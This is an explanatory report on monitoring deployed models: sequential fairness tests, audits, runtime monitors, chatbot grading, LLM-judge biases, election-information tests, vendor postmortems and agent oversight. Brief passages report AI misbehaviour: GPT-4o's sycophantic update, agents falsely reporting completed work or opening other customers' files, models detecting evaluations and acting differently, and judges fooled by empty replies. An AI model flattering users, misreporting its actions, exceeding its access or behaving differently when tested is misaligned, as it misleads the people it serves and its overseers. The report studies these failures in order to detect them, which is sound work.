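Her slight lead proves nothing yet. Her capital would reach 20 after seven more wins without a loss. At the true rates, she wins on 22.5% of pairs and loses on 7.5%, so her capital would reach 20 after about 80 pairs on average. With 120 flags a month in group B, that takes less than a month.

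If the officers treated both groups alike, wins and losses would be equally likely and of equal size, so her expected capital would stay at 1 however long she played. If she had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, she could raise her expected capital above 1 by stopping there, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor, not 5% per look. This result is Ville's inequality. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes a matching interval, the confidence sequence, which is valid at every sample size at once.

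A bettor who stakes only on group A will never discover that officers favour group B, so Chugg and colleagues split the money between two opposite bets and double the target for each. They also adjust the stake based on earlier results. To allow for a tolerable gap, the analyst subtracts it from the difference inside the brackets. As the gap shrinks, the expected wait grows slightly faster than one over the square of the gap, so a gap half as large takes at least four times as long to detect.

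Chugg and colleagues compared betting with ordinary tests repeated on each new batch, using data on credit defaults, income and health insurance. With a correction, the repeated tests were slower than betting. Without one, they were occasionally faster, but then they wrongly flagged fair models as unfair more than half the time.

Betting is slower to detect a change after a long quiet period because the bettor loses capital while the groups are treated alike. If the officers overruled 10% of flags in both groups, a fixed stake of 0.5 would typically shrink the capital to about 0.006 over 200 pairs. The bettor would then need about 130 extra pairs to recover if the officers changed their behaviour. An adaptive stake reduces the loss because it shrinks when there is nothing to win.

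Xu's solution is to start a new test every month and keep the old ones running. Each test produces a range of plausible values for the link between scores and early repayment, and the method raises an alarm when the ranges have no value in common. This gives a weaker guarantee, because the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, whereas a single bet has a 5% chance of ever giving one. Monitoring started in January 2016, and in April 2018 the method signalled that a model nobody had retrained since 2015 had become less informative. Xu also tests *which* loans people repay early separately from *how many*, so that a fall in interest rates, which makes many borrowers refinance at once, does not look like a failure of the model's ranking.

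### Audits from outside

An outside auditor may see only a system's decisions and may have to pay for each query. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) simulates this with models that predict income, comparing men with women. The auditor queried one person at a time and stopped when there was enough evidence that the gap was above or below a tolerance of five points. The audit ended without a verdict if it reached 4,000 queries or ran out of available cases first. Each row summarises 20 audits of one model.

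| Measure | True gap | Violation found | Passed | No verdict | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 17.2 points | 100% | 0% | 0% | 191 |
| Selection rate | 9.2 points | 75% | 0% | 25% | 2,349 |
| True positive rate | 8.2 points | 30% | 0% | 70% | 2,492 |
| True positive rate | 7.5 points | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2,751 |
| True positive rate | 2.0 points | 0% | 70% | 30% | 2,711 |
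| True positive rate | 0.9 points | 10% | 90% | 0% | 1,257 |

The audits found large violations quickly but usually reached no verdict on a model whose gap was one and a half times the limit. Access to the model's raw scores reduced the number of queries needed for the 9.2-point gap to about 700, but the auditor was then testing for a gap in average scores rather than a gap in decisions. The stopping thresholds also carry no exact guarantee about errors, unlike those for betting, and two of the 20 audits of the fairest model in the table wrongly reported a violation.

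A law with a numerical limit would have to specify what happens when an audit is inconclusive. If the regulator counts an inconclusive audit as a pass, companies with few customers from a minority group benefit from having little data. If the regulator counts it as a failure, some of those companies will fail without having done anything wrong. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors might reverse the usual question and require evidence that the gap is small. That seems right for a lender checking its own model, since the lender can collect more data and its applicants cannot. But a regulator that wants to impose a fine should have to prove the violation.

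### Monitors that report after every decision

Computer scientists have long used runtime monitors, programs that watch another system as it operates, to check aircraft and networks. Henzinger and colleagues apply the idea to fairness with monitors that output a new interval of plausible values for a fairness measure after every decision. The user writes the measure as a formula of probabilities, such as P(yes given group A) − P(yes given group B) for demographic parity.

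What the interval promises depends on the version. A pointwise monitor has, say, a 95% chance of being right at any given moment. A uniform monitor has a 95% chance of being right at every moment, including all future ones. An alarm that sounds the first time an interval crosses a limit needs the uniform version, for the same reason that repeated p-values fail. For the simplest measure, the share of events of one type, the margins are

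pointwise: √[9m × ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2t]

uniform: √[9m × ln(π²t² ÷ 3δ) ÷ 2t]

Here t is the number of events, δ is the permitted chance of error, and m is an upper limit on the system's mixing time, roughly the number of steps until its starting point no longer matters. If events are independent, m is 1. After 10,000 events with δ at 5%, the pointwise margin is 4.1 points and the uniform margin is 10.1. An ordinary 95% interval for a share near 24% would have a margin of 0.8 points. The extra width allows for events that depend on one another, but a lender whose applicants are nearly independent would not need it. Henzinger and colleagues also offer a tighter version, with fewer assumptions, for cases where the monitor can see every state of the system.

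All of these monitors assume that the system's behaviour is fixed. Their estimate covers the whole history, so if the gap was 12 points for the lender's first 10,000 applicants and 22 points for the next 1,000, the estimate would be only 12.9 points. Systems whose decisions change the population they judge need different monitors.

*FairMon*, a tool by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), places more emphasis on ease of use. Users can write a rule such as equalised odds almost as it appears in a textbook, with one line for each error rate. They can restrict the rule to a recent window to exclude old data, and watch the result on a live chart. When data are scarce, FairMon can pull an estimate towards an expected value. Suppose the lender expects a flag rate of 24% and gives that expectation the weight of 50 applicants. If the model flags six of the first ten people in a new group,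 the smoothed rate is (6 + 12) ÷ (10 + 50), or 30%, instead of 60%.

Smoothing prevents some early false alarms but does not replace a margin of error, and Baumeister and colleagues describe none. Their tool raises an alarm when the estimate crosses the limit, whether the estimate is based on 30 people or 30,000. They used the tool on moderation decisions at the Google Play Store in December 2025. Online platforms must report such decisions to an EU database. Software handled over 90% of decisions about English and Italian content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. This weekly pattern suggests staffing more than chance, but without daily counts and margins of error, readers cannot tell how much of the remaining variation is noise.

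### How the methods compare

The table applies the main methods to the lender's gap in flag rates, with 1,000 applicants a month from each group. The gap widens from 12 points by either 1.7 points (one standard deviation) or 5 points. Delays are averages, in months.

| Method | Delay, 1.7 points | Delay, 5 points | False alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly test at the 5% level | 6 | 1 | One in 20 months |
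| Monthly test corrected for 240 tests | About 300 | 4 to 5 | One in 4,800 months |
| Control chart, three standard deviations | 44 | 2 | One in 370 months |
| Cumulative sum, usual settings | 8 | 2 | One in 170 months |
| Betting, best fixed stake | 6 | Under 1 | 5% chance of ever giving one |

The betting figures are optimistic because they assume that the bettor knows the best stake, bets in only one direction and starts on the day of the change. The other rows assume that monthly results follow a bell curve. Every row treats the launch gap of 12 points as exact, although a launch test on 1,000 people per group could easily be off by 3 points. The runtime monitors do not fit in the table. The general version of Henzinger and colleagues' monitor has a uniform margin of 10 points or more after 10,000 decisions, so it would take years to confirm either change. FairMon's false alarm rate depends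 entirely on how much data its window contains.

For routine monthly figures, the cumulative sum is probably the best choice. It detects small changes nearly as fast as an uncorrected test, with about an eighth as many false alarms. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) also found, in experiments on stable models, that repeated uncorrected tests far exceeded their intended 5% false alarm rate, while schemes based on cumulative sums roughly kept to it. Betting is better suited to an audit that may end in an accusation, because its guarantee does not depend on a bell curve or a planned number of looks, though it does need pairs that fairly represent the two groups. Neither method can make up for missing or wrong outcomes.

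### Groups too small to test

The hospital with 50 sepsis cases in one group has several options, none of them very good. It can use three years of data, which would cut its margin of error from 12 points to about 7, but a problem that began six months ago would affect only a sixth of the cases.

A hospital can pool data with others that use the same model. Twenty similar hospitals would have 1,000 cases a year between them. Pooling works only if the model behaves similarly at every hospital, which the second version of Epic's sepsis model did not. Merging small groups, as LinkedIn did, also adds cases but can hide a problem in one of them. Smoothing a small group's rate towards the average can hide a problem too, because it shrinks real gaps along with those caused by chance.

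Case review yields more information per patient. Zhou and colleagues designed a betting test for reviewers who look at perhaps 10 to 50 cases and choose which kind to examine next as they go. The reviewers test the claim that a system meets a minimum standard in every sizeable subgroup. If the standard is 90% accuracy and a reviewer suspects the true figure is 60%, each error multiplies her capital by 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4, and each correct output multiplies it by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 0.67. Seven errors in 20 cases raise a starting capital of 1 to 84, past the threshold of 20, while six raise it only to 14. A review this small can therefore detect a gross failure, but not a gap of five percentage points. The reviewers may also learn why the system failed, which an error rate would not show. For example, they may find that nurses recorded a vital sign differently for some patients.

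Sometimes there is not enough data to tell a real change from chance. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit gives the same clean result when there is no gap, when the auditor looked in the wrong place, and when the group was too small. In their simulations, the number of significant results had only a moderate rank correlation with the size of the gap (0.56). The correlation was stronger (0.78) when they divided the gap by the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect.

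A deployer should print that smallest detectable gap next to every clean result. For the hospital, it is 17 points at 80% power. The hospital could report that the measured gap is 5 points, that the true gap may lie anywhere from −7 to 17, and that the test would probably have missed anything below 17. It should also report how long a better answer would take. With ten times as many cases in the larger group, the smaller group needs about 640 cases to detect a difference between 75% and 80%. At 50 cases a year, collecting them would take almost 13 years, and by then the hospital will almost certainly be using a different model.

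## Monitoring systems that generate text

The lender's loan-default model gives one of two answers, and the borrower's repayment record eventually shows whether the answer was right. The lender's chatbot is harder to check. If a customer asks whether she can repay a loan early, many replies would be acceptable, and a reply can be entirely true but leave out the fee she will have to pay. Someone has to decide what counts as a good answer before anyone can calculate an error rate.

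These systems also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. Rao and colleagues give this as one reason why tests before launch are not enough. Suppose the chatbot gets the question about early repayment wrong one time in ten. A tester who asks it five times has a 59% chance of seeing only good replies, and would have to ask it 22 times to have a 90% chance of seeing a bad one.

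Most deployers also rent the underlying model from a supplier, which may change the model or the software around it without telling them.

### A routine for the lender's chatbot

Suppose the chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a month, 500 of them in Spanish. The lender should sample whole conversations, because a reply such as "yes, that's fine" can't be judged without the question. A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 in Spanish. If 9% of conversations contain an error, the margin of error for Spanish would be more than 12 percentage points. Sampling 200 in each language cuts that margin to 4 points. To get the overall error rate, the lender then weights the English result by 95% and the Spanish result by 5%. The margin for the overall rate is 3.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the random sample.

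Before anyone reads the sample, software should replace names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of ChatGPT, went further by having a language model analyse the private conversations and showing human raters only conversations from public datasets. This protected users, but it meant that people checked the model's judgement only on the public conversations, not on the private ones being studied.

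Reviewers then need a written rubric. de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, offer a good one. They tested six chatbots on US voting rules for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, and compiled a reference answer to each question from official sources before grading. The lender could adapt their grades like this:

| Grade | Voting question | Question about early repayment |
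|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | Correct, current and complete for what the voter asked | Gives the right fee and explains how to pay |
| Incomplete | Correct at its core, but a voter who follows it could miss a deadline or lose a vote | Says early repayment is allowed but omits the fee |
| Outdated | Presents old dates or a changed law as current | Quotes last year's fee |
| Inaccurate | Contradicts the reference answer or invents a requirement | Says early repayment is forbidden |

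They recorded refusals separately. The definition of "incomplete" is the most useful part of the rubric because it depends on what would happen to someone who followed the advice. Without that definition, one reviewer might fail a reply for omitting a trivial detail, and another might pass a reply that costs the customer $300.

The lender also needs a fixed set of perhaps 200 questions with reference answers. It should ask the chatbot each question several times, through the same interface that customers use, after any change to the model, the chatbot's instructions or the documents it searches. It should also repeat the test every week in case the supplier has changed something.

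Answers to fixed questions can also change because the world has changed. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* describes a study that questioned models repeatedly during the campaign. Fortune (2025) reports that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models linked Biden less strongly with almost every adjective except "incompetent". The researchers do not claim that the news caused this. Reference answers also go out of date, so each should have a review date. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a British test in which fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots presented old information as current, and several applied one rule to the whole UK when its four nations had different rules.

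Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in the question set. But customers complain about what they notice, such as rudeness or a reply in the wrong language. An eligible customer who believes the chatbot when it tells her she cannot apply for a loan has no reason to complain. Ratings can also mislead, because people may give a thumbs-up to a pleasant reply that is wrong. The lender should use complaints to find new kinds of error and use the random sample to estimate how common they are.

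### How far to trust a model judge

People can read 400 conversations a month but not 10,000, so many organisations use AI models to grade replies. They usually check a grader by measuring how often it agrees with people, but a poor grader can still have a high agreement rate. In the earlier example of a bank's chatbot, the grader agreed with people on 376 of 400 replies, or 94%. A grader that passed every reply would have agreed with them on 364, or 91%. The bank's grader caught only 16 of the 36 replies that people marked wrong. The bank should therefore report the share of wrong replies that the grader catches, 44%, and the share of replies it flags that people also marked wrong, 80%.

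Model judges work best when the rubric consists of small, concrete questions about a reply. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues had 262 physicians write criteria, such as whether a reply advises emergency care, for replies in 5,000 health conversations. GPT-4.1, used as the judge, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

In 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues used a model to classify how chatbots responded to false claims about elections. They checked 5% of its classifications by hand and estimated its accuracy at 92% to 100%. But that sample was about 30 replies, and even a perfect score on 30 replies is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%. For the harder task of grading answers about voting rules, they used a model only to suggest possible errors, and seven analysts assigned the grades.

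Model judges also have biases that a human reviewer might not share:

- **Order.** A judge may favour a reply because it comes first. Eloundou and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the replies swapped, and averaged the results.
- **Suggestion.** When they told their judge which reply went to a man and which to a woman, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did the same after they swapped the labels. Hiding the labels reduced the problem.
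- **Favouritism.** Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compared judges with human experts and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs too generously, along with those of related models.
- **Empty answers.** In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues showed that judges comparing replies with a correct answer sometimes passed a reply containing only a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:".

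Newer judges may have less of each bias, but a deployer can't assume this. A new judge can also make the chatbot seem to improve or decline when only the grading has changed. The lender should keep a few hundred human-graded conversations, run every new judge on them, and correct the monthly figures with fresh human grades, as Zhang and colleagues do in their continuous monitor.

### Swapping names

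A tester can check whether a chatbot treats groups of users differently by sending it the same message under different names. Social scientists Bertrand and Mullainathan used this method in a 2004 study of hiring, and reported that invented job applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

The method has a statistical advantage. Suppose the lender replays 1,000 customer questions, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The chatbot gets 60 wrong under the first name and 80 under the second. If those were different questions, the margin of error on the two-point gap would be 2.2 points, and the gap could be chance. But the questions are the same, and 50 of them go wrong under both names. Only the other 40 matter, 10 that go wrong just for A and 30 just for B. The standard error is

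√[40 − (30 − 10)² ÷ 1,000] ÷ 1,000 = 0.0063, or 0.63 percentage points

The margin shrinks to 1.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance.

Eloundou and colleagues applied the method at OpenAI to 1.1 million English prompts that paying ChatGPT users had sent up to January 2024, and to public conversations. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. The researchers took the first message of each conversation and generated new replies under names typical of men or women, and of four racial groups. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else.

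The researchers used a judge to look for pairs of replies that fitted a harmful stereotype. One user had asked for "5 simple projects" for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on whether the user's name was Ashley or Anthony. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared.

Random variation alone will produce some pairs that look like stereotypes. If both names get education projects half the time, 25% of pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering, and another 25% will do the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

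net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that fit its reverse

In this case, the net rate is zero. If women got education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, it would be 36% − 16%, or 20%.

Across random prompts, the net rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in every model. When users asked for a story, it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, but was below 1% for the others. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in reply quality by gender or race. Human raters agreed closely with the judge about gender but less closely about race, so the low figures for racial stereotypes are weaker evidence than those for gender.

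A name swap detects only the effect of the name. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024), cited by Eloundou and colleagues, found that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles described them as less educated or less proficient in English. A chatbot could treat every name alike and still give these users less accurate answers. The lender can test for this by rewriting its fixed questions in simpler or less fluent English and in Spanish, keeping the facts the same.

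### Political even-handedness

Since 2025, developers have also published tests of whether their models favour one political side. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording for each topic that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model judge scores the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions drew the most biased replies.

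It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT replies showed any sign of political bias. That figure covers all replies, including those about recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of bias in replies to questions about abortion.

Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests, such as one to argue for the Democratic approach to health care and one for the Republican approach. A judge compares the two replies to see whether the model helped both sides equally well, and records refusals and whether each reply acknowledges opposing views. Across 1,350 pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

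Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, including its own, so the grades could have been biased in its favour. Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5, which gave the same verdict in 92% of the cases checked, while human graders agreed with one another in only 85%. The higher agreement between models does not show that they are more accurate than people, because models trained on similar text may have learned similar standards for what neutral language sounds like.

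In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that its developer should not intentionally build partisan judgements into its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in memo M-26-04 to write these principles into contracts, obtain documents about each model and give users a way to report violations. The memo sets no test or passing score. The neutrality principle also concerns the developer's intent, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic measure the model's outputs, so a good score on either company's test would be evidence that a supplier complies, but not proof.

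### Why these are not gaps in error rates

Measuring a fairness gap in the lender's default model means comparing real people in two groups, who may differ in income, credit history and risk of default. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* calls this third-person fairness, because an institution uses AI to make decisions about others. A name swap changes only the name, so base rates don't differ and the mathematical conflict between fairness measures doesn't arise. But the test ignores everything else that differs between the groups, including what they ask and how they write. If customers in group B mostly ask about a product that the chatbot explains badly, they will get more wrong answers than group A, and a name swap won't detect the difference.

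Tests for political even-handedness compare how a system treats different opinions, which can't be checked against outcomes the way loan predictions can be checked against repayment records. These tests can also conflict with accuracy. If one side in a dispute makes a false claim about voting dates, a chatbot that treats both sides' claims equally will mislead people. A deployer should therefore grade factual questions against reference answers first, and test for even-handedness only where informed people disagree.

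The lender also needs error rates by group for its chatbot. Rates by language are the easiest to obtain, because the language is visible in the conversation and the lender doesn't have to guess anyone's race.

### What outside tests have found

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters), is one of the largest international tests of chatbots on news. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They rated 2,709 replies for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added a slant to a source.

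In News Integrity in AI Assistants, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists checked answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of replies. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of replies, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its replies, while the other three assistants averaged about 34%. Replies about fast-moving stories were the worst. When the journalists asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, 48% of replies had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% when they asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

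The journalists asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it may have made sourcing harder. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences. Still, the BBC's results improved between two rounds of the research, with the share of replies that had significant problems falling from 51% to 37%. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the 45% figure, which was by then more than a year old and not a reliable description of current chatbots.

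Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several organisations tested chatbots' answers to questions about voting. In June, de la Fuente and colleagues asked each of six chatbots 150 questions about voting in ten states, in English and again in Spanish. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 did best at 89%, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84%. With 150 questions each, that difference could easily be due to chance. Meta's Muse Spark did worst at 61%, and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, the overall figure fell to 55%, and every chatbot did worse than in English.

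Inconsistent grading does not seem to explain that drop. Analysts reread 300 answers side by side, from the questions where the English and Spanish grades differed most. However, the researchers ran each question only once and chose states with recent changes or disputes, where errors are more likely.

Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on a larger test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which continued through the autumn. Researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two kinds of Google AI search. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required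 step. About a third of Claude's answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong, as were about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. For the same voting questions, 32% of requests in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English.

NPR asked the suppliers about these results for "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers" (November 2026). Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

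Anthropic's objection also applies to the June test, in which de la Fuente and colleagues tested five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces. The objection may matter to voters, but it does little to reassure a company that builds its own chatbot on a developer interface, because its customers get the version without the consumer safeguards unless the company adds safeguards of its own.

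*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots for addresses across the country, and found frequent errors despite OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships to supply reliable election data. Some errors came from websites that themselves seemed to be AI-generated. The States United Democracy Center (2026) found that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study in which the failure rate for election answers was 36% or 90%, depending on how failure was defined.

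| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | A significant problem on any of five criteria | 45% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
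| Gardner, voting logistics | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Gardner, voting logistics | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

The table can't show whether chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, because each test used different questions and standards. Measuring a trend requires repeating the same test, and *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous outside monitoring partly for this reason.

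A failure rate is also more informative when compared with the rate for whatever people would use instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary web search. Chatbots were less likely than search results to expose users uncritically to false claims from foreign states, while the AI summaries above search results were more likely to do so. The lender could likewise grade a sample of its call centre's answers with the rubric it uses for its chatbot.

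### Failures that routine checks missed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, as *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains. The automated test results looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the test and trial results over the expert testers' impressions. It had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which it believes helped weaken the signal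 that had kept flattery in check. A live trial was unlikely to reveal the fault, because people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly.

A variation on the name swap could have caught the problem. A tester presents the same bad business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and counts how often the model praises the user's version and criticises the stranger's.

In July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code that fed material to the model, saying it had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. Because the failure began outside the model, testing the underlying model by itself would not have revealed it.

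*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the company's systems. The first began on 5 August 2025, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Anthropic introduced the other two on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other could make the system discard the most likely next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the routing fault far worse, and it peaked two days later at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September.

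A fault that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes the average error rate. If it spoiled half of those replies, it would raise an error rate of 9% to 9.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a tester would need to grade about 82,000 replies from before the fault began and as many from after. But later requests from an affected user tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got bad replies repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Breaking the results down by server would have made the fault much easier to find.

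Anthropic gives further reasons for the delay. Its tests were noisy, and Claude often recovered from single mistakes, which hid them from the scores. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Users complained, but the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. A deployer cannot see its supplier's servers, but it can record the time, model version and platform of every reply to compare complaints with the dates of known changes.

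### Agents that act over many steps

An agent carries out tasks as well as writing replies. Suppose the lender's agent takes 20 steps to collect an applicant's documents, check her income, fill in the application and submit it. If each step goes right 98% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, a monitor that grades single steps would report 98% accuracy, even though only 67% of applications would be correct.

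The agent's closing message is weak evidence that it completed the task, because an agent can report that it has submitted an application when it has not. The lender should check its own records for the application and confirm that the income is right. The lender also needs a log of every action the agent takes, since an agent can get the right result in an unacceptable way, for example by opening another customer's file.

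Average success can also hide inconsistency. Yao and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, measures how often an agent succeeds at the same task in every one of several attempts. If an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts and its failures are random, it will complete only 33% of tasks five times out of five. If it always fails at the same fifth of tasks, the figure is 80%. The second agent is easier to manage, because the lender can identify those tasks and give them to staff.

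Fairness checks also have to cover the steps an agent takes before a decision. A lender's agent might ask 30% of applicants in one group for a second proof of income but only 15% in another. If everyone eventually supplied it, approval rates would show no gap, even though the first group had waited longer and done more work. To run a name swap, the lender would need a copy of its system with invented accounts, since a test on the live system could submit real applications. It would also need a person or another model to play the applicant, because the applicant's later messages depend on what the agent does.

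Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them, and an agent that detects a test in such a copy may behave differently than it does with real customers. The lender should therefore compare the test results with a random sample of live action logs, graded by the same rubric.

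## When feedback and changing definitions alter what is measured

Collecting more cases narrows the margin of error, but it does not correct the distortion that arises when a hospital's alerts prevent the outcomes they predict, or when a lender changes its definition of default halfway through the year.

### When a correct warning looks false

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 60. Only 30 flagged patients then deteriorate, so measured precision is 30%, although 60% of the warnings were right. If another 40 patients deteriorate without a flag, the measured true positive rate also falls, to 30 of 70, or 43%, although the model caught 60 of 100 cases.

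Researchers call it performativity when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models that lead to the most successful treatments may appear the least accurate, and that doctors may then stop using them.

The effect can also create a fairness gap. Suppose two groups each have 100 flagged patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without treatment. If nurses reach the first group sooner, treatment might prevent deterioration in 30 patients there and only 10 in the second group. Measured precision is then 30% in the first group and 50% in the second, so the model seems to work worse for the group that received better care.

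A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. Similarly, a lender that charges risky borrowers more interest can make them more likely to default.

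A model can therefore do harm while its measured performance improves. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that stops giving radiotherapy to the cancer patients with the shortest predicted survival. Those patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy. With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind:

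| | Six-month survival, slow-growing | Six-month survival, fast-growing | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat everyone | 70% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Doctors follow the model | 70% | 20% | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model gets better at telling survivors from the rest.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing. If 60% of patients with a predicted risk of 60% still deteriorate, the alerts have not helped them. Steady calibration, which a lender would welcome, should worry a hospital that bought a model to prevent harm.

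A hospital still can't dismiss every fall in precision as a success. A model that had simply become worse could also show 30%.

### Telling a worse model from a successful treatment

The most reliable method is to withhold some alerts at random and see what happens to those patients. If the hospital withholds 20 of the 100 alerts and nobody treats those patients for other reasons, about 12 will deteriorate instead of six, and the estimate of precision will still have a wide margin of error, at 60% plus or minus 21 percentage points. Few hospitals could justify the extra harm for sepsis.

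In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) argue for withholding a score from some patients in less urgent settings. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. A random set of women would get ordinary care without the score, and analysts would use their outcomes to update it. The researchers admit that this looks ethically doubtful, but reply that a score refitted to women who took aspirin because of the old score would underestimate the risk for everyone. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm from errors and withheld scores need grow only with the two-thirds power of the population, so eight times as many patients means about four times the harm. The argument is persuasive for a score that needs regular updating, but much weaker for a hospital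 that only wants a monthly precision figure.

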